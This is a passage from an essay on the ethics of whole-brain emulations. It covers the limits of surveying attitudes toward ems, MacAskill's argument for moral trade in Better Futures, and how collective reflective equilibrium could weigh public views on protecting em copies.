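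Because no emulation exists yet, surveys can't show what people would give up for one, or how they would react to an em who remembered their wedding. Researchers also can't compare people's answers with their conduct, the way FeldmanHall and Bostyn did. They could get a little closer by describing one em and one decision in detail, including who would pay. But even the vivid version of the shock experiment relied on a stranger whom participants could meet, which isn't yet possible with an em.

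### Whether most people will aim at the good

The philosopher William MacAskill asks a broader version of Hanson's question in *Better Futures*, an August 2025 essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse. He argues that a future close to the best possible is a narrow target, because even a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could lose most of its potential value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or creating the wrong kinds of lives.

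MacAskill doesn't expect most people to work out what is good and then aim at it, though they might hit the target if they did. People who begin with different moral intuitions may still disagree after much reflection. Even if they all came to agree, they might not care enough to act on their beliefs. The second worry is close to Hanson's, and the experiments on money and shocks give it some support.

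MacAskill is more hopeful about bargains. If only a minority aims at the good, it could trade with people who want other things. A person who mainly wants a comfortable life might be satisfied with a tiny share of a very rich civilisation's resources and trade away his influence over the rest, for little in return, to people who care how it is used. MacAskill warns that such trade could fail if a few people held all the power or if some people used threats to extract concessions.

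This is a more optimistic use of deals than Hanson's critics would expect. Ems wouldn't need most people to care about them. If 5% of people cared a lot and the rest were nearly indifferent, the 5% could pay for the ems' free evenings. But the ems' employers wouldn't be indifferent, because those evenings would come out of their profits, and in a competitive economy they might have no profits to spare.

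### Testing public opinion against moral theory

There are reasons to distrust both what people say and what they do. *Collective reflective equilibrium in practice* (2021), by the ethicists Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane, proposes a way for governments to use public preferences without simply obeying them. Its example is the Moral Machine, a website on which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Among other things, they tended to spare people of higher social status.

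Savulescu and colleagues think a government should compare such preferences with how people behave and with competing ethical principles, then look for a policy that makes sense of as much of this as possible. It shouldn't turn the preferences straight into law or ignore them all, though it may disregard some altogether. The public's views should count for more where reasonable people disagree about the ethics than where there is an ethical consensus.

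The wish to stop firms from ending copies against their will would probably do well in this process. A utilitarian could support it where the copy's life was going well, and so could someone who believes in a right to life. Clients' reluctance to pay 5% more counts against it, but less so if they would support a law that also bound their competitors. Disgust at uploading would do less well if people could give no other reason for objecting. The link with sexual disgust doesn't prove the objection wrong, but it is a reason to ask people what else they have against uploading.

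The proposal is better suited to protecting existing ems than to deciding whether there should be a trillion of them. Moral theories differ sharply on the value of creating happy people, so public opinion would carry more weight in the process on that question. But this is also the question with which the public has the least experience, and the one whose answer could most easily change with the wording.
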